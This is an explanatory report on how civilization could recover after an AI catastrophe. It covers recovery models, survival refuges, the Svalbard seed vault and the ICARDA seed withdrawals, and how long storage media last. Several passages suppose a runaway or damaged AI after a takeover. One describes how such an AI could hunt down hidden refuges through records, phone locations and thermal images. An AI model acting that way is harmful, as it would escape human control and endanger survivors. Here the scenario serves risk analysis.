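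The mine is good evidence that the coal exists, but its output depends on enormous machines that survivors could not run at first. It is also in Wyoming, too far away to help survivors in New Zealand. People far from a mine could use charcoal, as part of Brazil's steel industry does today. Forests would grow back over abandoned farmland within a decade or two, according to Dartnell, so wood would be plentiful early on. Later, the growing population would need the land for food again, leaving less for trees. England reached that limit in Elizabethan times, when wood near the towns grew scarce and people turned to coal. In an earlier essay, Dartnell judged that an industrial revolution with no coal at all would be very difficult at best.

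Wind and water could supply some of the electricity. Rodriguez reports that researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it, while supporting one European takes about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year. A town of 10,000 people living as Europeans do now would need about 8,000 such windmills. The town could use far less energy, but making steel, brick and cement would still take a great deal of heat.

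Metals are less of a problem for a first recovery, because the old cities are full of them. Sulfur, which survivors would need to make sulfuric acid, is harder to get now that people have mined most of the accessible volcanic deposits. Survivors could extract it from pyrite, a common mineral, if they knew enough chemistry. Such shortages make written knowledge more valuable, since the easiest methods would no longer work.

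### Was the industrial revolution a lucky accident?

Karim Jebari argued in a 2019 talk that farming would likely recover, but saw much less reason to expect industry to return. Many societies developed farming independently, while only one developed industry, although China and Bengal had most of the supposed ingredients. MichaelA (2020), in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, answers that other societies may not have had time to develop industry on their own. If two societies tend to reach the same invention several centuries apart, both can discover farming before either learns it from the other. Industry spread within decades, so any society that might have developed it later would have got it from Britain first.

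This reply weakens Jebari's argument without showing that industry was likely, because one case is compatible with an industrial revolution every thousand years or every hundred thousand. In the comments on the post, David Manheim makes a stronger point, that the main thing people in earlier societies lacked was the awareness that progress was possible. Survivors would know that billions of people once had flying machines and instant communication, and this knowledge would be hard to lose.

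Knowing that something is possible doesn't always help, however. Rodriguez gives the example of Roman concrete. Builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. Rodriguez responds that modern societies have millions of libraries, from which survivors could learn what they couldn't learn from ruins. If an AI disaster corrupted the record, this would be true only of books printed before the corruption began.

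### A damaged climate

Climate change is the main reason Rodriguez became less optimistic. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. Repeated attempts to rebuild would then all fail for the same reason, and waiting longer would hardly help.

In a passage from his book that appears in Schliesser (2022), *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, MacAskill grants that warming of seven to ten degrees would do enormous harm in the tropics, but he finds it hard to see how even this could lead directly to collapse. The environmental writer Mark Lynas, by contrast, told 80,000 Hours that collapse was 90% likely at five degrees, though he also thought that people could still grow crops in places such as Alaska at six degrees.

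Those are mostly judgments about whether heat would bring down a working industrial society. Survivors of an AI disaster would face the heat after industry had collapsed, without air conditioning or synthetic fertilizer, and perhaps without the roads they would need to move north. A climate that rich countries could endure might still be too harsh for people trying to rebuild.

### More than one recovery

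Discussions of recovery usually treat it as a single hurdle, according to *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*. The post defines recovery as regaining enough technology for a civilization to cause its own collapse again, so a successful recovery would return people to a dangerous stage.

The forum writer Arepo replaces the single hurdle with a chain of states. After a catastrophe, people may be struggling to survive, preindustrial, industrial, or in a "time of perils" when they have the means to wreck their own civilization. The later states are settlements on several planets and then around several stars. Arepo treats the last state as permanently safe, but people may go extinct from any earlier one. The chain is a Markov model, so the chance of each move depends only on the current state.

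In the simplest version, these chances are the same on every pass. In the decay version, they also depend on how many collapses have come before, because each civilization uses up the easiest coal and phosphate and leaves some of its metal too corroded to reuse. As an invented example, if each recovery has a 95% chance, three in a row have an 86% chance. If the chance instead falls from 95% to 80% and then to 60%, three in a row have only a 46% chance.

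If decay is steep, people have a limited number of attempts to rebuild, and saving resources for later attempts may do more good than speeding up the first recovery. Nuclear war would also be worse than a pandemic that killed as many people, because it destroys materials that several later civilizations could have used. An AI attack confined to networks and control systems would be more like the pandemic in this respect.

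A third version models the time of perils year by year, so it also includes smaller setbacks. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% a year, a depression that sets progress back ten years adds about two percentage points to the total risk. A revised version, *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, counts an extremely well-maintained bunker system as a separate settlement if it is isolated enough to survive a disaster that destroys the others.

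*Two tools for rethinking existential risk* offers calculators based on these models, into which users enter their own probabilities. The calculators are useful for finding out which assumptions two people disagree about, but they can't supply the probabilities, and nobody has observed a global civilization go through the whole chain.

### A simulation of ten futures

Celia Blanco, Jacob Haqq-Misra and George Profitiliotis put numbers on repeated collapse in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*. They simulated ten imagined societies for 1,000 years each. A society has a level of technology, T, which starts at 1, and a stock of resources, R, which starts at R₀. In every active year,

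T rises by r, and R falls by δ.

The society collapses when the stock runs out. It can also collapse at random, with a yearly probability h that represents outside hazards, including misaligned AI. In a collapse, R drops to zero and T drops to c_f × T, where the *collapse factor* c_f is the share of technology that survives. Nothing then changes for r_d years, the *recovery delay*. After that, R returns to r_f × R₀, where r_f is the *recovery fraction*, and growth resumes.

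| Scenario | Kind of society | R₀ | δ | c_f | r_d | r_f | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | Centralized, authoritarian | 400 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| Wild West | Deregulated, fragmented | 700 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Golden Age | Egalitarian, abundant | 2400 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Living with the Land | Low-impact, cyclical | 600 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.10 | 0 |
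| Transhumanism | Post-biological | 2500 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.0005 |
| Sword of Damocles | High-tech, high-risk | 1600 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Restoration | Rebuilding after a collapse | 400 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| Ouroboros | Repeated collapse and regrowth | 800 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 70 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Deus Ex Machina | Aggressive expansion | 900 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 70 | 0.35 | 0 |
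| Out of Eden | In harmony with nature and machines | 2700 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Ouroboros faces no random hazards, so its path can be calculated by hand. It uses 1.3 units a year from a stock of 800 and runs out in year 616. Its technology grows by 0.0015 a year and has reached 1.92 by then, but the collapse cuts it to 1.15. After 70 idle years, the stock returns to 280 units, which last 216 years. A second collapse, around year 902, cuts technology from 1.48 to 0.89. Another 70 idle years follow, and technology ends the millennium at 0.93, slightly below where it began.

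Ouroboros was still active 86% of the time, because the team counts any year with resources left as active, whatever the level of technology. The team ran each scenario 200 times with small random changes to most of the parameters, and Ouroboros was active 87% of the time on average. A civilization can therefore be active for most of a thousand years and make no net progress.

Across the ten scenarios, the active share ranges from about 0.38 to 1.00. Golden Age and Out of Eden score 1.00 because they use up no resources and face no hazards, so they cannot collapse. Living with the Land scores lowest. The paper describes this society as low-impact but gives it the fastest resource depletion of the ten.

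Blanco and colleagues chose these parameters to fit the stories and did not measure them. They assume, for example, that centralized societies typically recover in 40 to 60 years and oligarchies in 50 to 100, and state that such values are "not based on empirical observation". The range from 0.38 to 1.00 is the result of ten sets of assumptions, not a forecast.

The team varied the parameters one at a time in the seven scenarios that always collapse. The depletion rate and the recovery fraction had the largest effects, except in Sword of Damocles, where the random hazard mattered more. These results partly reflect how widely each parameter varied. The depletion rate ranged from 0.1 to 2.5, and at 0.1 the stock in Ouroboros would last 8,000 years. In a hand calculation for Ouroboros, the recovery delay also affects active time slightly more than the recovery fraction does. Varying the delay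 moves the active share between 83% and 99%, while varying the fraction moves it between 79% and 93%.

The team reports that the collapse factor has a negligible effect on the results. This follows almost directly from the published equations, in which T never affects R or the chance of collapse. A society that keeps 90% of its technology runs out of resources on the same day as one that keeps 10%. So the result is not evidence that preserving technology is unimportant.

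The recovery fraction has a related problem. The team links it to preserved knowledge in the discussion, and suggests that recovery kits and seed vaults would raise it, but in the equations it restores only resources. The simulation shows that a society with more resources after a collapse stays active longer, but not whether an archive would have that effect. It also empties the stock of resources after every random disaster, although an AI attack on power grids would leave coal in the ground.

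Dolgonosov (2020), in *A knowledge-based model of civilization under climate change*, puts knowledge into the equations themselves. Let N be the population and Q the *active knowledge* that living people hold and use. Then

dQ/dt = wN − Q / (hN)

Here w is the knowledge each person produces per year, and h (unrelated to the hazard rate above) sets how long knowledge stays in use, which is longer in a larger population. In equilibrium Q = whN², so a population that falls to a tenth of its size can sustain only a hundredth as much knowledge. Dolgonosov fitted the model to historical data and found that civilization either stabilizes at over 10 billion people or goes extinct, depending on how fast it loses knowledge and how badly warming harms it.

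That all-or-nothing result comes partly from the form of the equations. Population growth depends on N² and losses on N, so below some threshold a population can only shrink. Yet a few million people at the end of the last ice age were enough to start the growth that led to the present, so the real threshold, if there is one, must be low. Dolgonosov also assumes that knowledge is lost once nobody is left to use it, so survivors in the model cannot relearn chemistry from a library book.

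## Refuges on paper and seed vaults in use

In Dolgonosov's model, a population that falls below some threshold can only shrink. If real populations have such a threshold, a small group that stays above it could determine whether humanity recovers. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) made an early argument for refuges along these lines. For many kinds of disaster, severity seems to follow a power law, so events ten times as deadly are rarer by some fixed factor. If that factor is three, the deadlier events still kill over three times as many people in total, and most of the expected harm comes from the worst ones. Hanson concluded that this holds for wars and earthquakes, but there are no past AI catastrophes to fit a curve to.

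Hanson, an economist, also expects large disasters to reduce output by more than the direct damage suggests, because tools, skills and suppliers have to match. A workshop with all its machines and mechanics still stops if it can't get a part it needs.

### What a refuge has to supply

Nearly everything known about refuges comes from designs. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2014) reviewed three proposals, by Hanson, Jason Matheny and Karim Jebari. Matheny wrote in 2007 that he knew of no remote, self-sufficient and permanently occupied refuge meant to protect humanity from a range of disasters.

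A refuge has to keep out whatever is killing people outside. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (2015), by Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra, sets a standard called surface independence, under which the people inside should need nothing from the land surface, the sea surface or the air. This suggests sites underground, under water or in space. Jebari proposed permanently occupied underground refuges. The idea comes from safety engineering, where barriers between parts of a system stop a failure from spreading, even one that nobody foresaw. Constant occupation also avoids a weakness of government bunkers, which people may not have time to reach.

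A refuge can easily store a year's food, but growing food underground takes a lot of electricity. An adult eats about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day, and crops grown under electric lamps convert only about 2% of the electricity into food energy. The lamps would therefore use roughly 120 kilowatt-hours per resident per day, or a steady 500 kilowatts for a refuge of a hundred people. Each resident would need most of the output of one of the windmills in Rodriguez's draft, and relying on windmills would make the refuge dependent on the surface.

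Hanson thought that a refuge for as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances. Matheny supported this with genetic studies suggesting that the Americas and Polynesia were each first populated by fewer than 100 founders. Other estimates of the smallest viable population go as high as 40,000. Growing at 1% a year, 100 people would take about 1,800 years to become 8 billion. The group would also need both women and men, but the US government built Mount Weather, one of its main bunkers, as an all-male facility.

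The skills residents should have are more contentious. Hanson argues that a hundred people can't run an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one, that their machines would soon break, and that their books would have little practical use. He would fill the refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with their tools. *Building sanctuaries to increase civilization's resilience* (Haqq-Misra, 2014) instead proposes "archival sanctuaries", which would offer food and shelter but mainly store information on farming, energy, town planning and teaching.

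Each makes sense for a different disaster. If the hundred are the only people left, Hanson is probably right. If millions of others survive, they will include plenty of farmers, and a working library with people who understand it would be a rarer contribution. In that case the refuge also needs a way to rejoin the world, such as radios, vehicles and a way to tell when it is safe to leave. Haqq-Misra leaves open who would choose a sanctuary's contents, and who would build and guard it.

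### Beckstead's doubts

Beckstead describes building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then help civilization recover when those outside could not have managed without them. A refuge raises Q, the chance of coming through an AI catastrophe without permanent ruin, by at most the probability that the people inside both survive and prove indispensable to recovery. To use invented numbers, if they survive 80% of such catastrophes and are indispensable in 1% of the ones they survive, Q rises by at most 0.8 percentage points.

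The third condition fails surprisingly often. Some disasters would kill the people in the refuge too, and others would leave so many survivors outside that the refuge would hardly matter. Beckstead could think of only two disasters in which a refuge might hold the last people alive: an engineered pandemic and a "cobalt bomb" meant to spread long-lasting radiation. He doubted both scenarios.

Many people are also already in places that would serve as refuges. Switzerland has shelter space for its whole population, with about four and a half months of food. A US nuclear submarine carries over 100 people and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. More than 100 peoples live in near-complete isolation and know how to survive without modern technology. After a social collapse, the stock of food and skills in a purpose-built refuge would be tiny compared with what remained outside.

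One reply is that people could leave their shelters in the middle of a famine. The Swiss food lasts for months, and even commercial shelters for wealthy customers often hold only a year's supply. The isolated peoples could outlast the famine, but Beckstead accepts that they may be less likely to rebuild an industrial society, which they have shown no wish to join. Jebari replies that refuges guard against disasters nobody has thought of. Beckstead answers that nearly all the known disasters are too destructive or not destructive enough for refuges to matter, and he expects the unknown ones to be similar. That is a reasonable guess, though known disasters are weak evidence about unknown ones.

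Beckstead does think refuges could help survivors coordinate. Scattered survivors may have all the necessary skills between them but fail to find each other, while people in a refuge would already be together, with food, tools and a plan. But he suspects that money would do more good spent on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, spreading useful skills and stocks more widely, or testing ways to expand food production quickly.

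Governments have recently returned to building shelters to prepare for war. In June 2025 Ralph Tiesler, the head of Germany's civil protection office, announced plans for a million shelter spaces, many of them in tunnels, underground stations and basements. Such shelters would save lives by protecting people from missiles for hours or days, but they contain none of the things needed for rebuilding.

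### Islands and good farmland

A whole country could serve as a refuge, and it would already have farmers, engineers and hospitals. In 2020, New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked 20 island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic. They scored each nation from 0 to 1 on measures of population, location, resources and society, with the best nation on each measure getting 1, and then averaged the scores. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland, and the others scored noticeably lower.

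In a second study, on nuclear winter, Boyd and Wilson first removed islands that normally produce less than 2,200 kilocalories of food per person per day, then compared the rest on other sources of resilience. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland again did well, as did the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. But when they looked closely at New Zealand, they found that it could feed itself and might still break down, because it relies on imported fuel and makes few of the spare parts that its power stations and farms need. Averaging hides this kind of weakness, because a country that scores 1 for food and 0 for machine parts still averages 0.5, even though it can't keep its tractors running.

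The Global Sociotechnological Resilience Index scores land in small squares across the world, leaving out governments and existing industry. Each square gets 1 to 6 points for each of five things: a mild climate, the calories its soil could yield, minerals and energy, nearness to fresh water, and safety from natural hazards. Total scores can range from 5 to 30. Statistical tests identify 218 clusters of high scores. The largest are in the eastern United States, the Pampas of Argentina and Uruguay, and south-eastern Australia. New Zealand has only a minor cluster, and Iceland scores badly because it is cold and grows little food.

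The two rankings suit different lengths of recovery. In the first years after a disaster, Iceland's working government and its hydroelectric and geothermal power would matter much more than its soil. If recovery took centuries, governments would change, and good soil would matter more. Neither ranking measures how well a place can run without its networks, which matters most after many AI disasters. The index also leaves out the risk of attack, although five of its ten largest clusters lie at least partly in the United States, China, France or Russia, all of which have nuclear weapons.

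Isolation can also come from policy, but it then lasts only as long as the government and the public are willing to maintain it. *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2022) treats China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of Covid-19. Western Australia is remote, but China has long land borders and over a billion people, and it kept the virus rare through strict controls. When the government dropped those controls in December 2022, the virus spread across the country within weeks.

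### Would a refuge help after an AI disaster?

Beckstead puts runaway AI among the disasters that no refuge can withstand, and hiding from such an AI would be difficult. The US government kept a bunker for Congress secret under a resort in West Virginia for three decades, until a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s. A capable AI could search satellite images, building records, bulk food orders and the phone locations of the workers who dug the tunnels for signs of a refuge. An underground farm that uses 500 kilowatts of power must release the same amount of heat, day and night, which could show up on thermal images.

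After a *failed* takeover, the objection is much weaker. Once someone has eliminated the AI, the remaining dangers are hunger and social breakdown, and Beckstead finds refuges most plausible in that situation. The refuge would probably have a different crew from the one Hanson imagined, because many of the world's small farmers would still be farming, while people who can restart a power grid by hand or rewind a transformer would be scarce. A damaged AI that was still active would be a harder case. A group with no network connection might go undetected while it was only trying to survive, but lose that protection as soon as it tried to rebuild.

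After a deliberate shutdown, technicians would need computers that had never been connected to the affected networks, so that they could check other machines before anyone turned them back on. A locked storeroom in each region, with tested equipment and paper instructions, would be much cheaper and more useful than a refuge, which few people would need. If AI providers merely failed or withdrew their services, a refuge would help very little.

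A corrupted record calls for isolating books and files instead of people, so a refuge could not let its library update automatically.

Beckstead leaves slow cultural decline out of his analysis because he thinks refuges could do little about it. That is true of a bunker with a year's food. A permanent community that went on practising a trade and teaching it to apprentices might do better, but it would have more in common with a Mesopotamian scribal school than with a shelter, and someone would have to pay for it for generations. (Havens for AI alignment researchers are meant to make a second development of AI safer, which is another matter.)

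### How the Svalbard vault works

Seed vaults have been used in a real emergency. A *genebank* is a collection of seed samples for plant breeders and researchers. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008, holds backup copies for genebanks around the world. It lies inside a mountain on an Arctic island about halfway between mainland Norway and the North Pole. The Nordic countries began testing the idea in 1984 by storing seed in an abandoned coal mine nearby, where the frozen ground kept it cold.

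*The Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, an article from the Nordic genebank NordGen, which handles the deposits, describes the site. An 80-metre tunnel leads to three chambers under 40 to 60 metres of rock. The rock is naturally at −3 to −5°C, and machines cool the chambers to −18°C, the temperature recommended for long-term storage. Depositors dry their seed and seal it in watertight foil packets, with at least 300 seeds of a uniform variety or 500 of a diverse one.

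A genebank is supposed to keep the original sample in long-term storage and a copy at a second genebank before it sends another copy to the Svalbard vault. The seed remains the depositor's property, and the vault's staff never open the boxes or give seed to anyone else. This rule has helped persuade countries that are on bad terms with each other to trust a vault in Norway, and South Korea, Sudan and Ukraine have all sent seed.

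The Svalbard Global Seed Vault held 1,401,285 samples in June 2026, according to *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026) by Norway's Ministry of Agriculture and Food. In October, 21 genebanks added more than 16,000 samples, including 773 from Ukraine, its first deposit since 2022, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026). Wheat, rice and barley made up over 40% of the collection at the end of 2024.

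In October 2016, heavy rain sent more water than ever before into the entrance tunnel of the Svalbard Global Seed Vault. The water never reached the seeds, though newspaper reports the following spring gave many readers the impression that the vault had flooded. Water had been leaking into the tunnel since the early years, and pumps had been removing it. Norway finished a new watertight tunnel in 2019, along with new cooling machines. The repair went smoothly because a rich government noticed the leak and paid for the work, whereas an abandoned vault would have had nobody to restart a broken pump.

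### The seeds from Aleppo

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept about 141,000 samples at Tel Hadya, south of Aleppo in Syria. Many were old farmers' varieties and wild relatives of wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas, from the region where people first domesticated these crops. When war broke out in 2011, more than 100,000 of the samples already had copies in the Svalbard seed vault. The staff sent three more shipments during the fighting, the last in January 2014, which brought the total there to 116,476, or 83% of the collection. They also sent Turkey 13,939 samples that had no other backup. The last staff had to leave later in 2014.

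A seed collection can stop being useful while all its seeds are still alive. ICARDA's cold store kept working for a time. But *Sowing the Seeds for Tomorrow*, an account of the first withdrawal published by Crop Trust, which helps fund the vault, explains that ICARDA could no longer plant the surrounding land to replace old seed, or send breeders the roughly 25,000 samples it normally distributed each year.

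In 2015, ICARDA began to ask for its copies back. It calls itself the first organization to do so, although NordGen had taken out three of its own barley samples the year before. The boxes went to two new sites, in Lebanon and Morocco, over four years. These are ICARDA's own figures:

| Year | Samples to Lebanon | Samples to Morocco | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8,781 | 29,290 | 38,071 |
| 2017 | 19,891 | 34,465 | 54,356 |
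| 2019 | 7,615 | 16,434 | 24,049 |
| All | 36,287 | 80,189 | 116,476 |

A few hundred seeds are too few to share, so the staff had to plant every sample and harvest more seed, sometimes over several seasons. Wheat and barley mostly pollinate themselves, so thousands of varieties can grow side by side. Faba beans and many fodder plants are harder, because a bee flying between plots will permanently mix two varieties. ICARDA grows these plants in 240 isolation cages in Lebanon and supplies 200 of them with bumblebees.

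The staff regrew more than 30,000 samples a year. The first return shipment to Svalbard contained 15,420 samples, and by September 2020 the total had reached 81,007. Further rounds of planting were due to last until 2030 or beyond. ICARDA has since returned to Syria. The Italian Trade Agency's *Rehabilitation of ICARDA's Gene Bank in Syria Boosts Food Security* (2026) reports that looters and fighting had wrecked the Tel Hadya site and that the original collection there was lost. By June 2026, ICARDA had opened a seed health laboratory in Aleppo and was receiving trainees at Tel Hadya (Food Online, 2026).

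The vault did what its founders intended, and without it much of this collection would probably be gone. But only one site had failed, and ICARDA had two host countries, foreign donors, airlines, irrigated fields and its own experienced staff. Rebuilding the collection still took more than a decade. After a global collapse, survivors would have the seeds but little of this support.

### How long the seeds stay alive

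Crop Trust's *More than 50000 seeds withdrawn from seed vault* quotes an ICARDA representative as saying that the 2015 withdrawal proved the seeds had kept "perfectly". The oldest had been in the vault for seven years, so this shows that the packing and freezing worked over that time, but not that seeds would keep for centuries.

Longer estimates come from an equation that the seed scientists Richard Ellis and Eric Roberts developed. Researchers store seed in warm, damp conditions, where it dies within weeks or months, and extrapolate to cold, dry ones. In its usual form, the equation is

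log₁₀ σ = K − C log₁₀ m − 0.0329t − 0.000478t²

where σ is the spread of the seeds' lifespans in days, m their moisture content and t the temperature in degrees Celsius. K and C depend on the species. A larger σ means that the sample takes longer to die off. Calculations of this type led to the often-repeated claim that barley could last 2,000 years in Svalbard.

The equation is more reliable for comparing temperatures than for predicting a date two thousand years away. If the cooling machines stopped for good and the chambers warmed to −4°C, seed of the same dryness would last about half as long as at −18°C. In an unpowered genebank at 20°C in a warm country, it would last about one-nineteenth as long as at −18°C. Because of the permafrost, only a very long blackout would ruin Svalbard's wheat, while many of the genebanks that own the original samples would be at risk of losing them much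 sooner.

NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025* describes a hundred-year test of how well stored seeds survive, using 14 crops from rice to lettuce. Every ten years, technicians will remove identical samples and count how many seeds germinate. The last seeds went into the vault in 2025, and the first results are due in 2030. Each test box also holds a paper report with the starting germination rates and laboratory instructions, so someone who found the boxes could continue the experiment without a computer.

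For ordinary deposits, nobody tests the seed in the vault. The genebank that deposited it checks its own stock from the same harvest, and sends a replacement when too few seeds sprout. If that genebank has burned down or has no staff, nobody will know that the seed in the vault is dying. Parts of the Svalbard collection are now old enough that NordGen expects replacement to become a major task.

### What is missing from the packet

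Suppose survivors reached the Svalbard vault and took one packet of wheat. Its 300 grains would weigh about 12 grams. If every grain produced 30, and people ate none of the harvest, they would have about 10 tonnes after four harvests and 290 tonnes after five, enough to sow over 2,000 hectares. If they managed only four grains for each one sown, as many medieval farmers did, they would have 12 kilograms after five harvests. One bad season early on could destroy the whole stock. The vault could provide crop varieties, but survivors would need another source of food for years.

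Most survivors would do better to start by planting grain from nearby barns than seed from a vault. The exceptions include hybrid maize, whose saved seed gives uneven and usually smaller harvests, and regions where people had eaten all their seed. Old varieties from a genebank might also suit farmers with no fertilizer, since breeders selected many modern varieties for fields that get plenty of it. The vault would be most valuable some decades later, if a new disease struck the few varieties everyone had been growing.

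Seed vaults hold very little of some staple crops. Farmers grow potatoes, cassava, bananas and yams from tubers, cuttings or shoots, because their seeds, if they produce any, grow into plants that differ from the parent. Genebanks keep these varieties as living plants, in test tubes or in liquid nitrogen. Test-tube plants need regular care in a lit and cooled room, and the nitrogen evaporates and has to be topped up. A long power failure could destroy these collections while the wheat seed in Svalbard was still in good condition.

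The ownership rule could also cause problems, because only the depositor may withdraw seed and a collapse might leave a genebank with no successor. The Norwegian authorities, if they still existed, would presumably then open the boxes for whoever needed them.

Anyone opening the boxes would need to know what was in them. NordGen keeps the main list in an online database. The vault's coordinator, Åsmund Asdal, told Piql, a Norwegian storage company, that existing systems were vulnerable over the decades or centuries the seed should last. NordGen therefore has the list printed on Piql's film. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Nanofilm will safeguard identity of the more than 1 mill seed samples* gives the film's life in cold storage as at least 500 years, based on tests. A strip of film on each box lists its contents, and larger rolls, stored separately, list the whole collection. People can read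 the film with an ordinary magnifying glass. By the end of 2025, every box from 2008 to 2023 had its strip.

So a catalogue that works without computers exists, on film rather than paper, but it gives little detail. Depositors must list each sample's number, species, country of origin, harvest year and number of seeds. That is enough to find barley from Syria, but not to learn which of several thousand barleys tolerates drought or resists rust. Those details are in the genebanks' own databases, and NordGen's form lets depositors add a web address for them. Some older information is on paper. For example, ICARDA printed catalogues of its chickpeas and lentils in the 1980s, but they leave out everything collected or measured since.

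Survivors without those databases could still sow a row from each packet and see what grew, as plant breeders did before computers. This would take land, several seasons and someone who could recognize a good plant. They would discover some errors quickly, such as missing packets. In 2023, NordGen checked its own deposits and found that 12 listed samples were not in the boxes. A packet of barley labelled with another barley's number is much harder to detect, because the seeds and plants look right until drought or disease reaches the field.

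## Knowledge archives: how long they last and who could read them

Most knowledge recorded recently is stored on magnetic disks, tapes or flash memory, rather than on film like the seed vault's catalogue. People can lose it when the medium decays or when the last machine able to read it stops working.

### How storage media decay

Cheap paper contains acid, which breaks its fibres and can make it brittle within decades. *Escaping the Digital Dark Age* (Brand, 1999) quotes a librarian's estimate that acid-free paper lasts 500 years in a library with decent air-conditioning, and that well-kept microfilm lasts as long. Microfilm holds shrunken photographs of pages, so its readers need a lamp and a lens. Both estimates assume that somebody maintains the building. If the library lost its roof, rain and mould could ruin the books in a few winters. Nickel corrodes very slowly, and engravers can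 etch it with pages that are legible under a microscope.

A hard disk stores each bit as the magnetic direction of tiny grains on a spinning platter. The magnetic pattern lasts about 25 years, according to DSHR's *Archival Storage* (2025), a talk by the digital preservation engineer David Rosenthal. Manufacturers build drives to last about five years, because customers replace them with denser ones by then. Seagate once made drives with a 25-year life and found that nobody would pay extra for them. Rosenthal had a miniature drive that still held its data after 26 years, but two of seven others in an old bag had failed.

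Flash memory, the kind in phones and USB sticks, holds data as electric charge, which slowly leaks away. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support page for its servers, says that a flash drive at the end of its rated life must keep data for at least three months without power. New drives keep it far longer. In 2020, Zachary Vance, a technology blogger, filled ten new USB sticks with random data and put them away. Tests up to 2026 have found no errors, according to 3DTested's *Unpowered flash drive data retention test shows promising results after six years* (2026), though ten sticks of one model are a small sample.

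Early warnings about compact discs were also too gloomy. Brand expected CD-ROMs to last about ten years. Rosenthal checked 45 recordable CDs and DVDs, the oldest from 2004, and all of them still read correctly. But stores are selling fewer drives that can read them.

Piql, which printed the seed vault's catalogue, also stores digital data on film, in patterns that look like tiny QR codes. History of Information's *The Arctic World Archive Intends to Preserve Digital Data on Piql Film* (2020) reports that the company has claimed the film will last 500 or 1,000 years.

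Microsoft's Project Silica stores data in glass. Extremely short laser pulses make microscopic marks in hundreds of layers inside a plate 2 mm thick, and a microscope and a machine-learning program read them back. *Project Silica* (Black, 2026) gives the capacity as 4.8 terabytes (TB) for a plate of the original kind and 2 TB with a simpler method that works in ordinary borosilicate glass. Writing is slow, at about 3 megabytes a second. Filling a 4.8 TB plate takes more than 18 days, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's latest glass storage breakthrough promises to hold data for 10,000 years*.

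DNA storage encodes data in the four chemical bases of synthetic DNA. It holds a lot of data in a tiny space, but water and oxygen break the strands. A machine that Microsoft and the University of Washington demonstrated in 2019 cost about $10,000 and took 21 hours to write and read back five bytes, according to Rosenthal. In 2026 the US Library of Congress prepared a one-gigabyte vial of DNA for a time capsule in Philadelphia meant to last 250 years, according to Artdaily's *Library to add cutting-edge molecular data storage device* (2026).

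### How tests produce claims of centuries

Nobody has watched a glass plate for 10,000 years. Researchers heat samples to speed up their decay, measure the rate, and calculate how slow it would be at an ordinary temperature. They usually rely on the Arrhenius equation, which describes how heat speeds up chemical reactions:

Speed-up = exp[(E / R) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here E is the energy barrier of the reaction that does the damage, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), and the temperatures are in kelvin. Suppose a film survives six months at 80°C, and E is measured as 100 kilojoules per mole. At 20°C decay is about 1,065 times slower, so the film should last around 530 years. If the true value of E is 20% lower, at 80 kilojoules per mole, the estimate drops to about 130 years, roughly a quarter as long.

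Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* gives an estimate of more than 10,000 years for how long data will last in the project's glass. The engineers reached it by heating the glass and using an optical method that detects fading marks without destroying the sample. In 2015, Robert Grass and colleagues at ETH Zurich sealed DNA carrying data in glass particles and heated it to 70°C for a week. They recovered the data without errors and calculated that the week was equivalent to 2,000 years of storage in central Europe.

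Such tests are good evidence about slow chemical decay, though they rely on the assumption that the same reaction would ruin a hot sample and a cool one. They don't measure the risk that a tunnel will collapse or that looters will take the metal box.

| Medium | Lifetime | Capacity | Cost | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid-free paper | About 500 years in a good library | About 3 kilobytes of text a page | Cents a page | Daylight |
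| Microfilm | About 500 years with care | Roughly 2,500 pages on a 30-metre roll | Cents a page | Lamp and lens |
| Etched nickel | Thousands of years, projected | 13,000 pages on a palm-sized disc | High, as few exist | Microscope |
| Hard disk | 5 years in service, about 25 for the magnetic pattern | Up to 40 TB | Tens of dollars per TB | Working drive, computer, power |
| Flash memory | 3 months at worst, over 6 years in one test of new sticks | Gigabytes to hundreds of TB | Several times that of disk | Computer, power |
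| Archival film | 500 to 1,000 years, projected | About 113 gigabytes a reel | Set by the vendor | Scanner and computer, or a lens for printed pages |
| Glass | Over 10,000 years, projected | 2 to 4.8 TB a plate | Cheap glass, but writing lasers start at about $50,000 | Microscope, computer, decoding software |
| DNA | Centuries or more if sealed and dry, projected | 1 gigabyte in the 2026 vial | About $3,500 per megabyte in 2017 | Sequencing machine, chemicals, computer |

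The storage medium is a small part of an archive's cost. In Rosenthal's example of a 720 TB tape library, the tapes cost about $4,000 and the robot that handles them costs at least $20,000. Amazon's cheapest archive service charges about $500 to upload a petabyte (1,000 TB), $10,900 to store it for a year, and almost $50,000 to retrieve it within a month.

### Is copying better than a durable medium?

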